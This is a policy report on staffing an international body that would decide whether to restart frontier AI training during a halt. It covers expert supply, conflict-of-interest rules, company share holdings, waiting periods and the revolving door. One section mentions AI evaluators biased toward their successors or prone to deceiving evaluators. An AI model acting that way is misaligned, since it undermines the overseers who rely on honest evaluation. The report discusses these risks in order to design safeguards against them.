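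The evaluators would mostly gain what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, because they would watch and ask questions but not run the training themselves. That might be enough for a panel member, provided the company did not choose which records they saw, as OpenAI at first did with Wijk and colleagues.

An evaluator embedded in 2027 would also learn far more before a halt began than afterward, when there would be no frontier runs to observe. The Associated Press notes that companies can restrict outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who needed a company's permission to return the next year would have a reason to go easy on it. States could remove that pressure by making access a condition of the halt agreement and having the body choose and pay the evaluators.

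Fellowships and grants would do more to increase the supply of testers and alignment researchers. AISI's Alignment Project supports 60 research projects with £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. According to the LessWrong post, the number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate it would double in less than four years, well within the length of halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Growth might slow if a halt made the field less exciting to new graduates, or if the companies stopped hiring safety staff.

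New public laboratories could employ the people fellowships train. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no US federal institution combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires, and proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department. Britain is expanding its existing laboratory, AISI, which will get an extra £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These laboratories would at first compete with the international body for the same few people, and would help it only after several years, when they had trained more people than they needed to keep.

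Public computing could give some of those people practice in training models. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British computing resources. Under the MIRI draft, a public laboratory could, with approval, train models using up to 10²⁴ operations. By the draft's figures, 320 H100 chips, costing about $10 million, would reach that limit in about five weeks. A government could easily afford to let dozens of trainees each take part in several such runs.

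Even the largest of these runs would be smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. Trainees would learn to prepare data, choose settings and find faults, but they would not see problems that appear only at full scale. To give them that experience, states would have to exempt a public run from the ceiling and create the kind of model the halt is meant to prevent.

### AI systems as substitute experts

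Existing AI systems could do some of the body's work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for Wijk and colleagues. The body's 40 capability testers would spend much of their time reading long records of models' actions. If AI systems cut the testers' work in half, the body could manage with 20.

The savings would be smaller for training scientists, where the shortage is worst, because their work would depend on the companies' records of earlier runs. If the body obtained those records, an AI system might help each training scientist cover twice as many requests. In the middle case, that would raise reviews from three a year to about six. Without the records, the system would have little more information than an outside academic.

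The strongest systems also come from the companies whose requests the body would be judging. Anthropic, which published a study of AI systems doing safety research in August 2026, would be one of the applicants. Even if a company never tried to bias its model in favour of a restart, the model could still misread evidence about its successors or slip into their point of view, as Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

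Conflict-of-interest rules for human experts don't fit AI evaluators well. A scientist with shares in a company can declare them and step aside, but a model has no shares to declare, and nobody can yet reliably inspect its motives. Forty copies of one model are also more likely than forty human testers to all miss the same thing. If the panel is looking for a tendency to deceive evaluators, an older model from the same company, used as a tester, might have that tendency too.

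The body could reduce these risks by never using an applicant's own models to examine that applicant's request. A competitor's model would avoid the applicant's influence but might bring in the competitor's. The body could run a model with openly available weights, such as Kimi K3, on its own computers, where the developer could neither watch it nor change it. The developer would still have trained the model, though, and it might be weaker than the best closed models.

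The body could test any system it used by planting 50 known faults in a set of training records and counting how many the system reported. If it found 45, staff could expect it to catch about nine in ten faults of the same kind. They would learn much less about faults that nobody had thought to plant, and choosing realistic faults to plant would take training scientists, whom the body is short of.

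## Conflict-of-interest rules for people with current company ties

The number of eligible experts depends partly on the body's conflict-of-interest rules, which states have not yet written. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a person's judgment or reasonably appear to. People can have a conflict without acting on it, so a strict rule will turn away some candidates who would have judged fairly.

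### Ties and remedies

Employees have the most at stake, since their pay, shares and careers all depend on the company. Other shareholders gain if a restart raises the share price, and consultants may hope for more work. Grants and free computing go to a scientist's laboratory rather than to her, but her assistants' jobs may depend on them. A spouse's salary and shares affect the household as much as the member's own.

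Agustín Reyna's *Declaration of interests*, filed in July 2026, shows how much a body can ask people to disclose. Reyna runs BEUC, a European consumer organisation, and sits on the management board of the European Food Safety Authority. The authority's form covers nine categories of interest, including investments, consultancy, research funding and intellectual property. For each interest he listed, Reyna stated whether it involved a close relative and what share of his annual income it provided. An AI body could add a category for computing and model credits.

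Disclosure thresholds from other fields would need adjusting. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a 2006 review, two US research agencies required scientists to disclose income above $10,000 a year or ownership of more than 5% of a related company. Five per cent of a company worth $100 billion is $5 billion, so a frontier developer's employees could hold fortunes in shares without reaching the ownership threshold.

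The mildest remedy is disclosure, which leaves the tie in place and lets others judge it. Recusal requires a member to step aside from a particular decision but lets them stay on the body. A stricter rule would require members to sell their shares or end their contracts before serving, and the strictest would exclude anyone with a current tie.

Recusal is enough for a panel member with a grant from one company when only that company's request is before the panel. It isn't enough for a general restart, because all the companies would benefit at once. Rivals also have a stake in a single company's request. If the panel approved an OpenAI run, Google could cite the precedent, and if it refused, Google would avoid facing a stronger competitor. A Google employee would therefore have to step aside from almost every decision, so the panel might as well give the seat to someone else.

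### Two existing rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the rules for the UN's AI panel. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share an affiliation. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, nor does it require members to recuse themselves. It excludes UN employees from the panel, but not those of any other organization.

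The biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page show that six of the 40 members hold posts at companies that develop or use AI:

- Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind
- Maximilian Nickel at Meta
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft
- Silvio Savarese at Salesforce
- Andrei Neznamov at the Russian bank Sberbank
- Román Orús at Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded

Four more members founded or run smaller firms, which brings the total to ten, a quarter of the panel. The biographies don't show whether all four still have a financial stake. Another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

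None of these companies has a second member, so the limit of two has not reduced the number of company ties. In principle, 20 companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats. The resolution also doesn't define "affiliation", and a professor whose laboratory relies on Google funding would presumably count as affiliated with her university rather than Google.

The EU's rule is stricter. Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the EU's Scientific Panel from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule covers every AI provider, so it would exclude an employee of Salesforce as well as one of Google DeepMind. If the UN adopted it, all six members with company posts would probably have to give up the post or the seat.

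Article 10 doesn't ban members from owning company shares, but they must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close relatives. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The Commission considers conflicts when it assigns members to tasks, and it can dismiss members who break the rules. The ban on company work covers only the term itself, so someone could join the panel the day after leaving a company.

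### The criticism from Umeå

On 8 July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the UN panel's first report had not shown the panel to be independent of either companies or governments. The UN report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

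Tucker and colleagues compared disclosure practices at three international bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' disclosure forms, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. Virginia Dignum, one of the co-authors, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

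The UN could meet part of this criticism without a new resolution by publishing the interests that candidates already have to disclose. Publication would matter more for a restart panel, because its members would vote on individual companies' requests. A company whose request was refused could then check whether anyone who voted against it had ties to a rival.

Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel relies heavily on evidence from AI developers, even though it warns in its report about developers assessing themselves. A restart panel whose members had no company ties would have the same problem if all its test results came from the applicant.

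### Whether ties change votes

The best evidence on votes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which often consults committees of outside experts before it approves a drug. These committees resemble a restart panel because their members vote on a company's application and many have worked for drug companies, but their votes are only advisory.

Peter Lurie and co-authors, including colleagues at the consumer group Public Citizen, studied all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004 (Lurie, Almeida et al., 2006, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*). They reported that at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict at 73% of meetings, but committee members stepped aside in only about 1% of cases.

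The researchers could compare the votes of people with and without ties at 76 meetings on specific drugs. People with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than others at the same meeting. For example, if 60% of members without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would have. Leaving out everyone with a tie lowered support for the drug at 31 meetings, raised it at eight and left it unchanged at four, but it never changed which side had the majority.

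An effect of this size would rarely decide a restart vote. Suppose seven of the 25 panel members had ties, and each of the seven would otherwise have had a 50% chance of voting yes. Raising that chance by 10%, to 55%, would add about a third of a vote on average, which would matter only when the panel was almost evenly split.

Lurie and colleagues cite a larger effect at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside their sample. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

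The link between company ties and favourable votes was strongest for ties to a competitor. That is odd if money was the cause, since a competitor would usually gain from a rejection. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with any tie may think more favourably of the industry. If so, selling shares wouldn't change their votes. The researchers found no link for ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 meetings to study.

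Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, used a larger data set of 1,379 members and found that those whose only financial ties were to the company applying for approval were more likely to vote in its favour. On that point, her result deserves more weight than the earlier one. She told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and doesn't want the FDA simply to count them.

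These studies don't show how a frontier developer's own employees would vote. Lurie and colleagues left out industry employees and non-voting industry members, and only 19% of the consulting ties with a stated value were worth more than $10,000. Someone whose salary and savings came from one AI company would have much more to lose.

### Whether equally good people without ties exist

Strict conflict-of-interest rules do little good if they exclude the only person who understands the question. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist took part in a meeting on a diabetes drug's heart risks, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

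The FDA commissioned the consulting firm Eastern Research Group to study this problem. In the resulting report, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 committee members on their experience, publications and citations. The 32 members who needed a waiver, meaning official permission to take part despite a conflict, averaged 0.40, against 0.31 for the others. They calculated that this gap equals about 260 publications, all else being equal. The index measures seniority and output, which may not reflect how well someone understands a particular drug.

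The researchers then looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers. They found 70 candidates, of whom 30 had stated in publications that they had no conflicts. That was enough to replace the members in every field except pharmacology. But the search was unreliable. All 17 members had conflicts, yet it found direct company ties for only 11 of them, and three had stated in publications that they had no conflicts. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that committees without conflicts might not be possible.

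The search found direct ties for 32 of the 70 candidates. If it missed ties among the candidates as often as it did among the members, about 49 had conflicts and about 21 (30%) did not. Nine of the 12 pharmacologists had disclosed direct ties, compared with one of the seven biostatisticians. Pharmacologists work closest to the companies' products, as training scientists do in AI, so the training scientists' seats on a restart panel, already the hardest to fill, would probably also be the hardest to fill without conflicts.

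The 30% figure also suggests that the earlier estimate for testers and alignment researchers may be too high. At that pass rate, the middle case would supply 36 recruits for the 57 posts instead of 90. However, the FDA's rules were broad and counted even shares owned by a member's employer. Narrower rules would exclude fewer people.

Several public interest groups reanalysed the study's data and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, took a middle position in 2008. FDA staff and former committee members generally agreed that the agency and the industry wanted the same leading experts, but GAO thought the agency, which had relied largely on word of mouth, might have recruited more easily with wider outreach.

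Later experience supports the more optimistic view. In 2007 Congress tightened the rules and limited the number of waivers, and since then members of the FDA's cancer-drug committee have rarely declared a conflict. This record doesn't show whether the committee lost expertise. The FDA could also recruit from medical schools across the country, while a restart body would have far fewer scientists who train AI models to choose from.

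### Whether company staff would favour a restart

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter published on 28 July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI development deliberately, but didn't ask for a slowdown now. Their request complicates the case for excluding company staff, which often assumes that they want training to go ahead.

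The signatories included people who train models. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at Anthropic. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Their comments appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which copied the list on the day of publication. Of its 1,134 entries, 267 were anonymous, or nearly a quarter.

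Support for the open letter varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Those who hadn't signed may have disagreed or not seen the letter in its first day. The same count lists 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than three times the 2025 headcount used to estimate the pool. If the number of people who train and test models has grown as fast, the pool is larger than estimated, but many of the new staff probably work in sales and support.

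Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign it without defying their employer. Signing also didn't commit anyone to a view on when training should resume. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed in their personal comments about what such tools should do. One OpenAI signatory promised to fight any permanent pause, and another wanted the United States to keep its lead.

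An employee could also support a general slowdown and still vote for her own company's request to restart. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can slow down alone without falling behind. A halt that bound every company would remove that problem, but the first company permitted to restart would gain an advantage over the others, so its employees would have a strong reason to want that permission.

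The letter's critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the letter, rejects this and says he believes every signatory he knows was sincere. He may well be right, but a small company whose request the panel had refused couldn't check whether a panel member from Google was sincere. The main reason to exclude current employees is that outsiders couldn't tell whether a vote was honest, whichever way it went.

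### Whether supporting a pause is a conflict

If company staff can't vote, the companies will ask why people who have campaigned for a pause can. The UN resolution's phrase "professional and personal interests" is broad enough to cover strong opinions, and treating them as a conflict has some support in medicine. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article on how treatment guidelines are written, cites a report on researchers who have staked their careers on one theory and would probably resist evidence against it. A safety researcher who has spent ten years arguing that current methods can't control advanced AI might also find it hard to accept that a company had succeeded.

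Tucker and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about the UN panel. They note that the panel's report emphasises catastrophic risk, a research interest of some of its best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

A rule against having an opinion on how fast AI should develop would exclude too many people. Anyone qualified to judge a frontier model has probably thought about the question, and those who haven't spoken publicly may hold views just as strong. A restart panel shouldn't exclude someone for signing "Pacing the Frontier" or for writing that the signatories were wrong.

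Advocacy justifies a remedy in two cases. Members who have publicly said how the panel should decide a particular request should recuse themselves from that request. And people whose salaries come from an organisation that campaigns for or against a restart have a financial interest in the outcome, much as company employees do. Reyna's declaration lists his job at BEUC as an interest that provides more than a quarter of his income, even though BEUC is a consumer group. Under the rule for company employees, someone who works for MIRI, ControlAI or an industry lobby would have to give up the job before joining the panel.

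The body could also ask every candidate to describe, in writing, one request they would approve and one they would refuse. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted on thezvi's blog, calls human security measures futile once AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Someone with that view might be unable to describe a request for such a system that they would approve, while an AI enthusiast might be unable to describe one they would refuse. Candidates could invent answers, but the body could compare these with their publications and, later, their votes.

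### Five invented candidates

The table applies the two existing rules to five imaginary candidates and suggests a rule for a restart panel.

| Candidate | UN resolution | EU regulation | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who trains models at Google DeepMind | May serve after disclosure, unless two colleagues already have seats | Must leave the job | Must leave the job |
| Security consultant who works for Anthropic ten days a year | May serve after disclosure | Must end the contract | Must end the contract |
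| Professor whose laboratory receives a grant and model credits from OpenAI | May serve after disclosure | Probably may serve, with a published declaration | Must step aside from OpenAI's requests, and end the support before voting on a general restart |
| Tester at a public institute whose husband works at OpenAI and owns $2 million of its shares | May serve after disclosure | May serve, with a published declaration | May not vote while he works there or owns the shares |
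| Researcher employed by a group that campaigns for a permanent halt | May serve after disclosure | May serve, probably with a published declaration | Must leave the job but may keep the opinion |

All five could serve under the UN resolution. The EU regulation excludes the consultant, who might earn $20,000 a year from Anthropic, but admits the tester, whose household owns OpenAI shares worth 100 times as much. The test in Article 10 is whether the member has a job or contract with a company, regardless of how much money is involved. That may be good enough for an advisory panel, because the Commission can assign the tester to other tasks, but on a restart panel she would vote on whether her husband's company could resume its main work.

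The professor's case is harder because so many academics are in her position. Her university would normally sign the grant agreement, so Article 10 probably wouldn't apply to her. Excluding all these academics would shrink the pool, but if they all voted on a general restart, many of the votes would come from people whose laboratories depended on the companies. Asking them to end the company support first is a compromise, and it would work better if the body replaced the lost money.

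States might want to allow exceptions, as the FDA does. According to GAO, FDA committee members generally can't take part in meetings that could affect their financial interests, but the agency may grant a waiver when its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict. On a restart panel, the Google DeepMind scientist would have the strongest case for a waiver, because scientists who train models are so scarce. But the same argument would apply to nearly all such scientists, and waivers would soon become routine. The body should limit exceptions to modest grants, set a maximum number each year, and publish its reasons for each one.

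## Hiring from the companies: pay, shares and waiting periods

A training scientist who resigns from Google DeepMind to join the panel is no longer a current employee, and she has the experience the body finds hardest to get. The middle estimate is 44 recruits for the 47 posts that require company experience, assuming that one eligible person in five would take the job. That proportion depends on what candidates would give up by leaving their companies and on the rules they would face before and after their service. The rules need to be loose enough to fill the posts but strict enough that a refused company or a rival government could not reasonably question the recruits' impartiality.

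### What the companies pay

Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put the cost of Anthropic's staff at more than $100,000 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. This is a company-wide average, so scientists who train models probably cost more. Much of the total is probably shares rather than cash. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion in share-based pay for the six months to June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about $69,000 per person per month if spread over the 5,300 people it employed in September, and more if spread over the smaller staff it had in the spring.

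Cash salaries are much lower, even at the top. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, earned a salary of about $706,000 in 2025 and received no new shares that year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a salary of about $654,000 in a package worth almost $18 million, about three-quarters of which was shares and share options.

Public bodies pay far less. The UN and the European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, pay staff by grade, and no career official in either earns as much as half a million dollars a year. Even if AISI spent its entire £66 million budget on its technical staff, they would get at most £660,000 (about $880,000) each, which is still less than Anthropic's average cost per person. CAISI could pay for about eight people at that cost.

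Suppose the body paid its technical staff and panel members $250,000 a year. Raising that to $1.2 million for the 47 people with company experience would cost about $45 million more a year, roughly half of AISI's budget. States that can agree to halt an industry could afford it. It would be harder to defend politically, because the training scientists would earn several times as much as the body's director. Still, higher pay might be worth the embarrassment if it persuaded more eligible people to join.

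### How company shares work

Even a $1.2 million salary would not replace what a scientist loses by resigning partway through a share grant. Frontier developers pay staff partly in share options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) and partly in restricted stock units (promises of shares once the employee meets certain conditions). Employees earn both over time, which is called vesting. Rao received 14 million options when he joined Anthropic in 2024. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, and they also depended on the company listing on a stock exchange.

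Employees who leave early normally lose their unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He would therefore pass a test for financial conflicts of interest that many of his former colleagues would fail.

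Few people are likely to follow him. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. So at least four in five had been there for 21 months or less. On a four-year schedule, more than half of their first grant had yet to vest.

While a company is private, its staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also preparing to list.

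Anthropic's employees can sell their shares only in stages after its listing. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results early next year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the sale goes through. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The agreement not to sell (the lock-up) also covers former employees, so resigning does not lift these limits, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

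NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units were worth an average of nearly $44 million per employee at the listing price. The average is about $43 million after subtracting what employees must pay to exercise the options. It is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, since people who joined early probably hold most of the total.

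### What a vote could be worth

A hypothetical training scientist has left Anthropic with 100,000 vested shares, a small fraction of the average holding. The first four prices in the table are real, and the last two are invented to show how a restart decision might affect her.

| Event | Price per share | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to investors, April 2026 | $25.91 | $2.6 million |
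| Listing price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $8.3 million |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $11.2 million |
| Close of trading, 20 November | $88.30 | $8.8 million |
| Panel refuses a restart (invented) | $60.00 | $6 million |
| Panel approves a restart (invented) | $100.00 | $10 million |

The difference between refusal and approval is $4 million, or 16 years of pay at $250,000. Her vote changes the result only if the other 24 panel members split 12 to 12. If each of them is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, the chance of that split is about 16%, and voting yes instead of no would be worth an average of about $645,000 to her. If each had a 70% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie would fall to about 2% and voting yes would be worth about $80,000.

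The share price might not move this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's listing documents as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A refusal would hurt a company with those plans and commitments. But a halt that bound every company would remove the threat from rivals, and could raise profits for a while if developers spent less on training. Either way, she would have a financial stake in the result, and other people could only guess which way it biased her.

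The same arithmetic can set a limit on shareholdings. If a vote may be worth at most 1% of salary, or $2,500, then in the evenly divided panel she could keep about 390 shares, worth roughly $31,000 at $80 each. Now that Anthropic is listed, many pension funds will own a little of it. Someone with $500,000 in a fund that had 2% of its money in Anthropic would have a $10,000 stake, which is below that limit, so the body could safely ignore diversified funds.

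### Selling the shares or putting them in trust

The simplest remedy is to require an expert hired from an AI company to sell her shares before she votes. A company could hardly object to the principle. Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of its board, and the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Mowshowitz points out, though, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

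The lock-up makes the timing difficult. If she had joined the body in December 2026, she could have sold 10,000 shares on the first day of trading and would still have held 90,000, worth $7.9 million at the 20 November price. After selling another 35,000 in early 2027, she would have 55,000 left, worth $4.9 million, which would come out of the lock-up in stages. The companies and their banks could agree to release recruits' shares early, and states could write that into the halt agreement. Otherwise she would have to stay out of votes on any restart for months.

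Selling is also expensive if the price later rises. Someone who sold 100,000 shares in April 2026 received $2.6 million for a holding worth $8.8 million in November. A scientist who expects training to restart soon will think the shares are cheap and will not want to sell them, while one who expects the halt to last for many years will be happy to. A rule meant to remove bias could therefore fill the panel with people who doubt that a restart is near. The body could reduce this effect by making sales less costly. For example, member states could let people who must sell postpone the capital gains tax, as the United States does for federal officials.

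A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, works less well than selling the shares. She would know what she had put in, so the trust would become blind only as the trustee sold them. While the lock-up prevented sales, she could work out roughly how much Anthropic stock she still owned. A blind trust would be a reasonable way to manage the proceeds after a sale.

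She would lose any unvested shares instead of selling them. If she had another 50,000 stock units still to vest, resigning would cost her about $4.4 million at the November price. Anthropic could let them vest early, but it would then be making a gift to someone who will judge its applications. If the body compensated all 47 recruits for losses of this size, it would spend about $207 million, more than twice AISI's annual budget. It would be better for the halt agreement to require every company to vest the shares of staff who join the body, by the same formula, so that no company was doing anyone a favour. The recruit would then sell those shares along with the rest.

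Former Google staff would find it easier to sell their shares, because Google's parent, Alphabet, has been listed for years. But those shares also give them an indirect stake in Anthropic, since Alphabet was set to become Anthropic's largest shareholder when Anthropic listed. The body's rules should therefore cover shares in companies that own large parts of a frontier developer.

### Promises to a former employer

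A scientist who has sold all their shares may still be bound by a non-compete clause, which bars someone from working for a rival for a time after leaving. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all such clauses. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its UK staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. An international body isn't a competitor in the usual sense, but a company could argue that a body employing its rivals' former staff might leak its secrets. Few people would leave a well-paid job without knowing whether a court would agree.

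Non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of a former employer, matter more for a panel. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign one or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI then apologised and released former employees from the terms. A panel member bound by such a clause might be unable to write honestly about why she refused her old company's request, or to explain to the other members why its earlier safety claims had been wrong. The halt agreement should cancel both kinds of clause for anyone who works for the body, and the body should ask recruits to show their exit agreements.

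Members would still have to protect their former employers' trade secrets. Someone who left Anthropic last year probably knows things about training that OpenAI would like to know. They could use that knowledge to ask better questions, but they couldn't reveal it in a published decision.

### How long to wait

The remaining tie is to former colleagues. A scientist who left a company last month may be judging work that she helped plan, done by friends who expect her support. A fixed waiting period between leaving a company and joining the body lets these ties weaken. US ethics rules are milder. They let new federal officials start work at once but generally require them to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year.

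A recruit's expertise also ages during a waiting period. Anthropic's figures, as Fudan University restates them, suggest that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them, doubles about every four months. In March 2024 models could handle tasks of about four minutes, and later ones reached 12 hours, a 180-fold increase. If the trend continued, models would be completing tasks about 2.8 times as long as those the recruit had worked with after a six-month wait, 8 times as long after one year, and 64 times as long after two.

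This doesn't mean her knowledge would be worth a sixty-fourth as much. What she knows about how a large run fails, or how developers talk themselves into trusting a test, would probably go out of date slowly. But her knowledge of the companies' current training methods would go out of date quickly, and a forecast for the next run depends heavily on those methods.

The calculation also assumes that training continues. During a halt, the frontier would barely move, apart from better ways of using existing models. Someone who left just before the halt began could wait two years and still have worked on the most advanced model in the world. But the body would have no recent training scientists for those two years, just when it was writing its tests and receiving its first requests for exceptions. It should therefore judge how current someone's expertise is by comparison with the newest frontier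 model anyone has trained, not by the time since they left. A scientist who worked on that model would count as current however long the halt had lasted, although her memory of the details would still fade.

A two-year wait would leave the body without staff when it most needed them. The body would do better to let recruits start at once but keep them away from their former employer's requests. Technical staff could examine other companies' requests from the first day. Panel members could vote on other companies' requests as soon as they had sold their shares, and on their former employer's after two years. No company should have more than one former employee among the panel's four training scientists, so that at least three could always vote.

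A general restart would affect every company, so the body would have to rely on staff selling their shares. A waiting period of a year or two would probably not remove the general sympathy with industry that may explain some votes on the US drug committees.

### Going back to the companies

Members might also worry about their next job. There is evidence on this from two American agencies, and it points in opposite directions.

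deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), studied lawyers who brought civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. If lawyers wanted jobs at the firms that defended accused companies, they might have gone easy on them. Instead, lawyers who later joined such firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, judged by measures such as the damages they recovered and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. The likely explanation is that defence firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. The researchers did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

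*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the reverse at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Later inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications.

The difference may lie in who does the hiring. An SEC lawyer can impress a future employer by beating it in court, while a patent examiner can please one by granting its applications. A restart decision looks more like a patent decision, because the company making the request is also the likely employer. The risk is probably greatest among the technical staff, because a tester can help a company by choosing a slightly easier test, possibly without anyone noticing, whereas a panel member's vote is visible.

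Training scientists would also benefit personally from a general restart. During a halt, nobody needs them to run frontier training, but after a vote to restart, several rich companies would compete to hire them. The body could weaken this incentive by barring former members and staff from working for any frontier developer for two years after they leave, and paying them during that time. If the 47 people with company experience served seven years on average, about seven would leave each year and about 13 would be in the paid waiting period at any time. At $250,000 each, this would cost about $3.4 million a year.

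Losing recruits is a bigger problem than the money. Two years away from the companies, after several years at the body, might end a scientist's career in frontier training, so fewer would apply. A shorter ban, such as one year, would deter fewer recruits but might expire during the hiring rush after a restart. Two years seems right for panel members, who could approve the restart themselves. For technical staff, one year would probably be enough, along with a rule that anyone who discusses a job with a company must stop working on its requests.

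### Loans and fixed terms

Some experts would come only if they could keep their old jobs. In a secondment, an employer lends the body someone who remains its employee. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) from April 2024 to January 2025 on loan from his university. The institute started with little money, and Reich (2025) jokes in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. American law allows outside organisations, often universities or foundations, to pay for people who work as full-time government employees.

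A university loan avoids the problem of unvested shares and gives a professor a job to return to. It would suit capability testers and alignment researchers, whom universities do train. But Reich, who was on sabbatical, left after about ten months, partly because he had other projects to finish before he went back to teaching. At four months a review, someone on the same terms could finish two and part of a third. The body would also have to check who was funding a loaned expert, because a foundation could lend someone whose salary came from a company or from a group that campaigns for a permanent halt.

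Taking a scientist on loan from a frontier developer would be worse, because she would still be its employee and could expect to go back. The rule for current employees would keep her off the panel, and the body shouldn't let her test models or write up evidence either.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check that states keep to the 1993 ban on such weapons, generally limits its staff to seven years' service. The limit brings in people with recent experience and prevents lifelong careers inside the organisation. Chemists trained in industry, universities and armies can replace those who leave.

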